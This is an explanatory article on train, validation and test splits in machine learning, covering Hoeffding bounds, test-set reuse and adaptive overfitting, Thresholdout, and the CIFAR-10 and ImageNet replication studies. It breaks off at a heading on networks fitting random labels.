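# Train, validation and test splits: what held-out data shows about generalization and what it misses about rare cases

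## What a held-out test measures and how it became standard

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer. A train, validation and test split divides the available examples into three parts. Engineers use the first to build a predictive model, the second to choose between versions of it, and the third to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong on new cases. Most claims of progress in machine learning rest on tests of this kind. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" the field depends on.

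### The three sets

Suppose a post office wants a program to read handwritten digits and has 70,000 images of them, each labeled with the digit the writer meant. The *training set* is the part of this collection that engineers use to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A simple model has a handful of parameters, and a large neural network has millions. The error on the training images is a poor guide to the error on new ones, because a program that merely stored the training images and looked up their labels would make no mistakes on them but would be unable to read any others.

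Fitting a model doesn't settle choices such as what kind of model to use, how large to make it and how long to train it. Engineers make these choices by fitting several candidates and comparing their errors on the *validation set*, which the fitting procedure never uses. In early stopping, for instance, the candidates are versions of one network at successive points in training, and the engineer keeps the version with the lowest validation error.

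The winner's validation error, however, tends to underestimate its true error. If twenty candidates would each misread 10 percent of all digits, their measured errors on 1,000 validation images will vary by chance, typically by about a percentage point around 10. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the twenty will typically have a measured error of a little over 8 percent, even though its true error is still 10 percent. The *test set* is meant to remove this bias. It plays no part in fitting or choosing the model, and the engineer uses it only when the model is final.

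Writers use the names "validation" and "test" inconsistently. Some who divide their data only in two call the second part a validation set and report the result as a test. Others, in both industry and academia, swap the words and "test" many candidates before they "validate" the winner on fresh data. More commonly, validation is for choosing a model and testing is for the final estimate, and many engineers avoid the ambiguity by calling the set used for choosing the development set. Readers of a paper that reports a "validation accuracy" need to find out whether the researchers also used it to choose their model.

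With only a few hundred examples, setting some aside for testing leaves noticeably fewer for training. *Cross-validation* makes better use of limited data. The analyst usually splits the data at random into k equal folds, often ten, fits a model on all the folds but one, and measures its error on the fold left out. After repeating this for every fold, the analyst averages the k results. Every example is used for both training and testing, though never for the same model. However, the average describes k slightly different models, and the one put into use is often yet another, fitted to all the data. Cross-validation therefore comes closer to evaluating the fitting procedure than to evaluating any one model, and its reliability is harder to establish. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, knew of only weak general results for some of its variants.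 Analysts also use cross-validation both to choose a model and to estimate its error, as *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, which repeats the problem of choosing and testing on the same data. Doing both requires nested cross-validation, with an inner round of folds for choosing the model and an outer round for estimating the error.

### Population error, test error and the generalization gap

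A held-out test is an attempt to measure a single number. Suppose that the cases a model will meet arrive at random from a fixed source, which statisticians describe by a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. The *population error* of a model f is the probability that it gets a case from this source wrong:

R(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ] for (x, y) from D.

Nobody can observe R(f), because nobody knows D. What a tester can observe is the *test error*, the share of n test cases on which the model is wrong:

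T(f) = (number of test cases with f(x) ≠ y) / n.

If the test cases come from D and the model was final before anyone looked at them, then T(f) equals R(f) on average over all the test sets that could have been drawn. On any one test set, T(f) will differ somewhat from R(f).

The *generalization gap* is the population error minus the error on the training set. (Some authors use "generalization error" for the population error itself.) A small gap means that the two errors are close, but both can be high. Langford's running example is a weather forecaster that answers "no rain" every day and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. This rule learns nothing from its data, so it will do about as badly on new days as on old ones, and its gap will be close to zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Every training image is most similar to itself,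 so the training error is zero and the gap equals the population error. It may still be the better model. *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reproduces a table of digit-recognition results from February 1999 in which a method of the nearest-neighbour family has a test error of 5.0 percent and a plain linear classifier 12.0 percent. The linear classifier has far too few parameters to memorize 60,000 training images, so it probably had the smaller gap despite its higher test error.

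### From character recognition to shared benchmarks

Around 1960, pattern recognition researchers were already asking how far to trust a held-out test. In his thesis, Highleyman (1961) worked out how to divide a fixed number of samples between designing a recognition machine and testing it, and how to place confidence intervals on the result. His article *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), in the Bell System Technical Journal, treats testing on patterns not used in the design as the normal second stage of a study. He wrote that the popular procedure was to estimate the machine's error probability as the share of test patterns it misread. He then asked whether this was the best estimate, how good it was, and how it improved with more samples.

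In practice, early experimenters with very small samples often designed and tested their classifiers on the same data, as Richard Duda and Peter Hart recalled in a 1973 textbook quoted in *Datasets*. By then, Duda and Hart had helped start the better habit of comparing methods on data that someone else had collected. In *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, Munson, Duda and Hart (1968) used Highleyman's hand-printed characters, on which general statistical procedures had error rates of 42 to 60 percent. They achieved an error rate of 32 percent by detecting edges in the images before classifying them. They also estimated the lowest error rate that people could achieve on the same characters and suggested it as a performance standard.

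Shared test sets became standard in the 1980s, as much for funding reasons as for statistical ones. American agencies had grown wary of artificial intelligence because its results often fell short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, proposed to win them back with stricter evaluation. For a speech recognition program that DARPA funded in 1986, he had the national standards institute, NIST, create and curate common data sets, and he judged success by performance on them. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, credits the scheme with making the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He recalls that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. TIMIT, a speech collection from this program, was released on CD-ROM in December 1988 with a fixed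 division into training and test data. Meanwhile, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began distributing small data sets from many fields in 1987. Researchers quickly adopted them because they could compare their results with earlier ones on the same task.

Later benchmarks used the same format on a larger scale. The most common version of MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions, Netflix kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them for a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Competitors could adjust their models to the leaderboard, so the first half worked much like a validation set and only the second was fully a test set. ImageNet, a yearly contest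 in labelling photographs that began in 2010, made neural networks famous when one built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin in 2012. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarking went from a tool for funding decisions to the dominant way of evaluating models. It counts the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis for predicting protein structures as the first for research driven by benchmarks.

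### The guarantee

A score on 10,000 digits is informative about all the digits that people will ever write because a model's error rate on a large independent sample is usually close to its population error. A fixed model f with population error p gets each case from the source wrong with probability p, however the model works. When n cases arrive independently, the number of errors X therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It remains to show that the share of heads is seldom far from p.

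Take some k with k/n below p and ask how likely it is that the model makes k errors or fewer. For any positive number λ, the event X ≤ k is the same as the event e^(−λX) ≥ e^(−λk). Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by that threshold. Applied here, it gives

P[ X ≤ k ] ≤ e^(λk) · E[ e^(−λX) ] = e^(λk) · (p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^n.

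The equality uses independence, which turns the mean of a product into the product of n identical means. The value of λ that makes the right side smallest turns it into exp(−n·KL), where, with q = k/n,

KL = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is a standard measure of how different two coins with probabilities q and p are, and it is never less than 2(p − q)². So the probability that the test error falls short of the population error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The same reasoning covers an overshoot, and the two together give

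P[ |T(f) − R(f)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality for the case where each outcome is simply right or wrong. Set the right side equal to a small probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|T(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40)/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A digit reader that misreads 5 percent of such a test set therefore has, with 95 percent confidence, a population error between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The confidence level means that at most one in twenty test sets drawn from the same source would give an estimate that is off by more than this margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and with only 100 cases it is almost 14 points. The margin does not depend on how many digits there are in the world. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by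 Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that, for averages in general, the necessary sample size depends on how much the quantity varies and not on the size of the population.

The square-root formula is convenient but gives slightly wider intervals than necessary. For his forecaster with 38 errors in 100, Langford sets δ at 0.1 and gets an interval from 0.26 to 0.50, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution (the distribution of heads in repeated tosses) gives 0.30 to 0.47. The excess width grows as errors become rarer. If a model's population error is above ε, its chance of getting n cases right in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than exp(−εn). So a model with no errors on its test set has, with probability 1 − δ, a population error of at most ln(1/δ)/n. For 10,000 cases and the same 95 percent confidence, that bound is 0.03 percent, much lower than the square-root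 formula gives.

### What the guarantee assumes

The coin comparison assumes that test cases are independent, like separate tosses. Langford acknowledges that his weather example only roughly meets this assumption, since one rainy day makes the next more likely, but says the approximation is reasonable for well-separated days. TIMIT's 6,300 recordings consist of ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and a recognizer that fails on one sentence in an unfamiliar accent will probably fail on the speaker's other nine. If all 6,300 recordings were independent, the margin would be 1.7 points at 95 percent confidence. If the recognizer got either all or none of each speaker's sentences right, there would be only 630 independent cases and the margin would be 5.4 points. The average score alone isn't enough to determine which margin is closer to the correct one.

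The population in "population error" is the source of the test cases, which may differ from the data a model is used on. In the older NIST collection behind MNIST, the training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high school students. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to such a test, because it does not require training and test data to be alike, so the score is a sound estimate of error on the handwriting of such students, but not on that of census employees. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources and split the mixture, because they thought the outcome of a learning experiment should not depend on which samples land in which set. That was sensible for comparing methods, but a post office also needs to know whether its customers write like this mix of employees and students, which no calculation on the test set can show.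 *Patterns, predictions, and actions* accordingly defines generalization as "doing well on more data from the same source".

The formula requires a model that does not depend on the test cases, because the derivation fixes f before the test cases are drawn. If the model was fitted to the cases, its errors on them are no longer tosses of a coin with probability p, so the formula gives no guarantee when applied to training error. Choosing a model by its test score also breaks this condition, though less severely, as does refining a model many times against the same test set, which is how researchers use most public benchmarks.

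*Correct labels.* T(f) counts disagreements between the model and the recorded labels. If 3 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a flawless model will appear to have a 3 percent error rate, and a model that has learned the labellers' habits may look better than it is. Adding test cases does not help, because the bound only tightens around the rate of disagreement with the labelling process. On a large benchmark, that process can involve many people; about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet. Once a test set has tens of thousands of cases, wrong labels on a few percent of them distort the result more than the sampling error that the formula controls.

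These conditions concern the data and how the test is run, not the model, and that is the method's great strength. The derivation did not use the number of parameters, the fitting procedure or any explanation of the model's answers, and Langford states his version for all distributions and all classifiers. A guarantee based on the training error, by contrast, has to account for every model that the procedure might have produced. The classical bounds of this type grow with a measure of the model family's complexity, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that a standard one becomes useless once the parameters outnumber the training examples, as they do in many neural networks. A held-out test of such a network is still just as informative as one of a simple rule like "no rain".

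### One number for many kinds of case

The generality has a cost, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Divide the population into subgroups that do not overlap and together cover everything, such as digits by writer's age or patients by disease. Let w₁, w₂, …, w_G be the shares of cases that fall in each of the G subgroups, and R₁(f), …, R_G(f) the model's error within each. By the elementary rules of probability,

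R(f) = w₁·R₁(f) + w₂·R₂(f) + … + w_G·R_G(f).

Population error, R(f), is the sum of each subgroup's error multiplied by its frequency. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test error is likely to be from this sum, but it doesn't separately bound the error on each subgroup. Two models with the same R(f) can distribute their mistakes across subgroups in entirely different ways, and the same test score, with the same margin of error, would be correct for both.

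Overall accuracy does not show how a model's accuracy differs between groups. One example is the Adult data set, nearly 50,000 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau database, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Datasets* reports that a standard logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, is right for about 85 percent of people overall, for 91 percent of those whose race is recorded as Black and for nearly 93 percent of women. If women make up about a third of the records, its accuracy for men is only about 81 percent. The model does well on women largely because almost none of the women in the data earned more than $50,000, so predicting that a woman earned less is nearly always right. The chapter adds that this pattern is unusual and that models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

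The sum weights each subgroup by its frequency, so a model can fail on almost every case in a rare subgroup with little effect on R(f). To check a particular group, a tester can apply the inequality to that group's test cases alone, with their number in place of n. This requires labels for group membership and enough group members in the test set to make the margin small enough to be useful.

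## Reused and rebuilt test sets, 2015 to 2020

The margin of error for a held-out test applies to a model that was final before anyone looked at the test cases. Researchers have almost never used public benchmarks that way. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. The count leaves out all the evaluations that went into each paper. Researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark, an incentive that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls an "iron rule", a phrase it takes from Hardt. After years of such competition, the best scores might have come to reflect little more than the particular images in the test set. Between 2015 and 2020, several groups worked out how severe this problem could be in theory and then measured it.

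### Why reuse breaks the guarantee

Testing many models is fairly harmless as long as nobody reacts to the scores. Suppose a researcher fixes K models before seeing any result. Each has a chance of at most 2·exp(−2nt²) of a test error that is off by t or more, so the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most K times as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the K models therefore satisfies

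|T(f) − R(f)| ≤ √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test cases and 95 percent confidence, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. If researchers chose all their models before seeing any test results, they could reuse a good test set almost indefinitely.

Choosing each new model after seeing earlier test scores can inflate the final score. Suppose a contest asks for 10,000 yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of every entry. A competitor submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. About 500 of them will score above 50 percent by luck, with an average of about 50.4 percent. She then submits the majority vote of those 500 lists. Each list is right slightly more than half the time on these particular cases, and the vote combines these small advantages, so her last entry will score about 57 percent on the contest's cases but only about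 50 percent on new ones.

Researchers can do something similar in good faith by keeping and combining the changes that raised a score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes unreliable leaderboards as widely observed in machine learning competitions.

The formula gives a margin of 2.3 points for the 1,001 lists the competitor tested, but her last score is seven points too high. For the margin to hold, K would have to include every model she might have submitted if the scores had come out differently. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives this count. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, so someone who follows a fixed rule could arrive at up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models after k rounds. With that number as K, the margin for 1,000 rounds and 10,000 cases is about 68 points, too wide to be useful. As a rule of thumb,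 the possible error grows like √(ln k / n) for k models fixed in advance and, in bad cases such as the majority vote, like √(k/n) for models chosen using earlier scores.

### The reusable holdout

One remedy, based on the same count, is to tell the analyst less. A score on 10,000 cases can carry about 13 bits of information, while a yes-or-no check on whether a model's training accuracy is roughly right carries only one. If nearly all the checks pass, even the complete list of answers contains little information. Suppose an analyst makes up to 1,000 such checks and has to stop after the fifth failure. There are then about 8 trillion models she could submit. Only the logarithm of that number enters the formula, so the margin is 4.1 points instead of 68.

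Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed this idea into two algorithms. SparseValidate relies on short answers, as in the example. Thresholdout, the better known of the two, also adds random noise. Their overview, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, sets out the procedure:

1. The analyst may do anything with the training set, but only the algorithm has access to the holdout set.
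2. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm computes its accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, say one point plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that this figure is about right.
4. If they differ by more, the model has overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and takes one unit off a budget that was set at the start. Once the budget is gone it gives no more answers.

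The noise makes the procedure *differentially private*, a term from research on protecting personal data. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example in the data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and colleagues prove that if such a procedure picks a model using n examples, the model's accuracy on those examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 6·exp(−ε²n). This bound is almost as good as the one for a model fixed in advance. Anything an analyst computes from differentially private answers is also differentially private, so the proof needs no assumptions about how she picks her next model.

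An analyst who uses fresh data for each of m adaptive questions needs data in proportion to m, and reusing one set with exact answers is no better in the worst case. Adding noise to every answer reduces this to roughly √m. Thresholdout needs only about ln m, multiplied by a factor that depends on how often the analyst overfits the training set. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use a dataset of n examples to accurately answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive questions. Thresholdout avoids this limit because most of its answers only repeat results from the training set.

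To show the danger, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation was confirmed on the holdout set, and combined them by vote. With 500 attributes, the resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on both sets. They based the experiment on a 1983 simulation by Freedman, who fitted a regression to pure noise, dropped the weak variables, refitted it to the same data, and got apparently significant relationships. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their own experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second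 experiment, where 20 attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The experiment shows that the method can work on a problem designed to defeat an ordinary holdout set. But it used a different kind of noise and smaller safety settings than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It also doesn't measure how often an ordinary holdout set fails when researchers aren't choosing among 10,000 columns of random data.

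### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, splits its test cases as the Netflix Prize did, into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner. It usually assigns the cases at random and doesn't tell competitors which part each case is in. Comparing the two scores can therefore test whether competitors have fitted their models to the public cases. If they have, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

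Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 34 of them the score was plain accuracy. The one with the most submissions, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and almost 250,000 public test cases. When the researchers plotted private against public accuracy for every submission, the fitted line was close to the line of equal accuracy in all but one of the 34 contests. They also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, since the competitors who made them had probably used the public scores most. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, these submissions scored only about one percentage point higher on the public part than on the private part. In a speech recognition contest, the top submissions scored slightly higher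 on the private part.

Five of the 34 contests had noticeably larger gaps, and each had a problem with its test data. One had only 90 public test cases, two had only 100 and 209 private ones, and one did not split its test data at random. The fifth had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the number of independent cases was far smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set that will be reused in this way.

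They did find signs of mild overfitting. If random division alone caused the gaps, large ones should be no more common among the best submissions than among each team's first submissions, but in the four largest contests they were. These gaps were still small, and with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny systematic gap is statistically detectable. Results were similar in the contests scored by other measures, although Kaggle's records don't allow the same error estimates for them.

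The strength of this study is that the cases were divided at random, so the private ones were not systematically harder. Its weakness is that Kaggle competitors have a good reason to be careful. They know that a hidden set will decide who wins, and many probably run their own cross-validation instead of trusting the leaderboard. Researchers publishing results on CIFAR-10 face no such check, and the benchmark has been in use for much longer than any contest. The Kaggle results therefore show that a test set can remain reliable after thousands of submissions, but whether a famous benchmark does has to be tested separately.

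### New test sets from the old recipes

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after a first report on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Neither benchmark had unused images left from its original collection, so they collected new ones by following the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original images came from, using the same search keywords, and two graduate students did the original labellers' job. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them in the same way. They compared the ImageNet results with scores on the original 50,000 validation images, because most researchers had been using those for both development and testing.

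Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model also lost 6 points by the more lenient measure of whether the right label is among a model's first five guesses, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed. These are some of the results that they list (accuracy in percent):

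| Benchmark and model | Old images | New images | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

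A drop of this size looks at first like the damage that theory had predicted, but it has three possible sources. Let T and R be a model's error on the old test set and its population error on the source of that set, and let T′ and R′ be the same quantities for the new one. Then

T′ − T = (R − T) + (R′ − R) + (T′ − R′).

R − T is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which reuse has made the old score too good. R′ − R is the *distribution gap*, which appears if the new images are harder than the old ones. T′ − R′ is sampling error, which is unlikely to be much more than one percentage point with 10,000 new images. A single model's scores can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, so Recht and colleagues tested dozens of models from a decade of research.

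Suppose that reuse had inflated the scores. The newest models should have suffered most, because they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. Part of each gain on the old test set would then have come from fitting those particular images, and a gain of one point there would have been worth less than a point on the new images. A line fitted to new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope below 1. The lines that Recht and colleagues actually found were

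new = 1.69 · old − 72.7 for CIFAR-10, and

new = 1.11 · old − 20.2 for ImageNet,

with 95 percent confidence intervals for the slopes of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. On the ImageNet line, a model that goes from 60 to 80 percent on the old images goes from 46.4 to 68.6 percent on the new ones, a gain of 22.2 points. The later models kept all of their advantage and added to it.

A slope above 1 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because a harder test can produce one by itself. A model that gets 98 percent of the old images right has fewer borderline cases to lose than one that gets 86 percent. Recht and colleagues illustrate this by assigning every image a difficulty and every model a skill, so that the model is right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed and the new images are harder by a fixed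 amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount for every model. It falls by 0.42 to 0.47 for the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table, and it doesn't tend to fall further for the better ones. It falls by 0.31 to 0.36 for the eight ImageNet models. The best ImageNet model loses slightly more than the weakest ones, but the difference is equivalent to only about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

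So the CIFAR-10 results look very much like those of a uniformly harder test, and the ImageNet results allow at most a small effect that grows with tuning. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison could not detect a penalty that hit all models equally. To rule one out, they would have needed a truly random sample from the original source. It is hard to see why reuse would penalize all models equally, though, when some were tuned much more than others. CIFAR-10 had probably seen much more tuning than ImageNet, because experiments on small images take little compute, and it showed no more sign of overfitting. A new MNIST test set, which Yadav and Bottou released in 2019, showed no sign of overfitting either.

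### Where the lost accuracy went

If reuse wasn't the cause, the new images must have been harder, even though the researchers had closely followed the original procedure. They mainly suspected the step in which people check the labels. For ImageNet, each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate photographs and selected the ones that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who select it, and images with a low selection frequency tend to be confusing or badly framed.

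Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of candidates and checked the labels in all three by hand. For their main results, they used a version that matched the selection frequencies of the old images class by class, with an average of 0.73 against 0.71 for the old images. Average accuracy on this version was 11.8 points lower than on the old set. It was only 3.2 points lower on a version with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a version made of the most frequently selected images, with an average of 0.93. Average accuracy therefore varied by 14 points across the three versions, about as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the convolutional networks since AlexNet. However, difficulty for a model isn't quite the same as difficulty for a person. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did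 about equally well on the old and new images that the models found hardest.

This explains how a test set can be harder, but makes the drop on the matched version more puzzling, since those images should have been as easy as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

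The pool of Flickr candidates contained many mediocre images, whereas the old ImageNet images had already been selected for quality. Among images that eight out of ten workers had selected, the Flickr candidates were therefore more likely than the old images to be mediocre ones that had scored well by chance. The same bias makes the best of twenty candidate models look better on the validation set than it is. In a simple version of their model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with ten workers per image produces a set in which about 71 percent of images follow the intended distribution and 29 percent are no better than the raw pool. Using more workers per image reduces the bias, but no finite number eliminates it.

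They then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2 percent and the new ones 80.7 percent, so the new set was harder after all. Their workers selected more of both the old and new images than the workers in the original experiment had, which suggests that the two experiments differed in other ways, so they also reanalyzed the data of Recht and colleagues. When they repeated the matching with five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

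Correcting for the bias by reweighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because the remeasured frequencies were still noisy, though less so than before. A standard statistical adjustment for this remaining bias (the jackknife) lowered the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise lowered it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the way the new set was built.

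The remaining 3.6 points could come from other small differences between the images or from overfitting by reuse, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, a decade of reuse can have inflated the average ImageNet score by at most about 3.6 points. Nobody applied the same correction to the CIFAR-10 drop, where two students had chosen the images and there were no selection frequencies to correct.

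### Why reuse did so little harm

The majority vote of coin flips shows that reusing a test set can, in principle, lead to overfitting, so something about ordinary research must prevent it. One explanation is that researchers pay attention mainly to new records. Blum and Hardt showed in 2015 that a leaderboard stays accurate for much longer if it reports a score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, and the research community may follow a similar rule without meaning to. Other researchers have found that a test with many classes is harder to overfit than one with two, and that analysts overfit less when they make little use of old results.

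Mania and colleagues add a testable explanation, that the models are very similar. They counted how often two of the 66 ImageNet models from the study by Recht and colleagues were both right or both wrong about the same image. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made mistakes independently, they would agree in this sense with probability μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂), which averages 0.62 for these models. The actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8 percent of the images and wrong about the same 4.7 percent.

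A test set can be used to evaluate more models when the models are similar. The formula for K models adds up K separate chances of being misled. This is too pessimistic if the models make almost the same mistakes, because a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will also overstate the accuracy of the others. With 50,000 test images and a permitted error of one percentage point, the ordinary calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, it rises to about 100 million.

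These figures are for models fixed in advance, but the worry was about models chosen in response to earlier test results. Mania and colleagues can prove a better bound for those only if all the models a researcher might have ended up with are similar to one another, which nobody can observe. They did find that models from an automated search, which used earlier results to choose what to try next, were also highly similar. On CIFAR-10, 20 random models from such a search agreed on 97.5 percent of images, compared with about 94 percent if their mistakes had been independent. By contrast, the coin-flipping competitor's lists agree with each other only half the time. The similarity explanation is plausible for image classifiers trained on the same data by similar methods, but whether models for other tasks are as alike was an open question. Similarity is also only one of several mechanisms that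 may have worked together.

### Rankings instead of scores

Rebuilding test sets changed scores much more than rankings. On ImageNet, a score of 83 percent fell to 72 percent on new images meant to be equivalent, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, has since based a general defence of benchmarks on this contrast. He agrees with all the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reward the use of quirks in the data, transfer badly to the real world and depend on poorly rewarded labour. He even calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical rules and made progress anyway. But he argues that critics and defenders alike have focused on the wrong output, accuracy figures, which don't carry over even between similar data sets. Rankings mostly do, so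 he considers them the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

Model rankings can carry over to different data sets as well as to rebuilt test sets. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 has much smaller images and far fewer classes. Researchers also built a data set called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

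A ranking should be more stable than a score for a simple statistical reason. Harder images or wrong labels tend to hurt all the models, and whatever hurts them equally doesn't affect the comparison. Chance also matters less. If two models agree on 85 percent of 50,000 images, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 0.3 points. It would be about 0.5 if the models made independent mistakes and were as accurate as the average model in the study by Mania and colleagues. Even so, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the research of Hardt's group, calls it unclear why benchmarks should give reliable and valid rankings after such extreme reuse. Hardt himself limits the claim of reliable rankings largely to the ImageNet years. Language models train on different and often unknown data, which may have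 prepared some of them better for a given test, and when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

The stability of the rankings is also easier to achieve than it sounds. The ImageNet models in the study by Recht and colleagues ranged from about 21 to 83 percent accuracy, and only a very poor test would misrank models that far apart. Near the top, the order did change. PNASNet came first on the old images with 82.9 percent and third on the new ones, while NASNet-A went from fourth, with 82.5 percent, to first. Both got 72.2 percent of the new images right. Papers often claim progress based on differences about as small as the 0.4 points between these two models on the old images.

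The ranking doesn't show how often a model will be wrong, which is what matters most to someone who wants to use it. A hospital or a car maker needs to know whether the best available model is good enough, and the best of 66 models may not be. Every model was wrong on the same 4.7 percent of the ImageNet images that Mania and colleagues examined. Removing those images would not change the order of the models, so the ranking contains no information about failures that all the models share.

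Rankings based on average error also depend on how common each kind of case is. Suppose one case in a hundred is of a rare kind. Model A gets all of these wrong and 4 percent of the others, for an overall error of about 5 percent. Model B gets all the rare cases right and 6 percent of the others wrong, for an overall error of about 5.9 percent. A will beat B on any large test set with the same mix of cases, even a carefully rebuilt one, so a user who cares about the rare cases and relies on the ranking will pick the wrong model.

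## Networks that fit random labels, 2017

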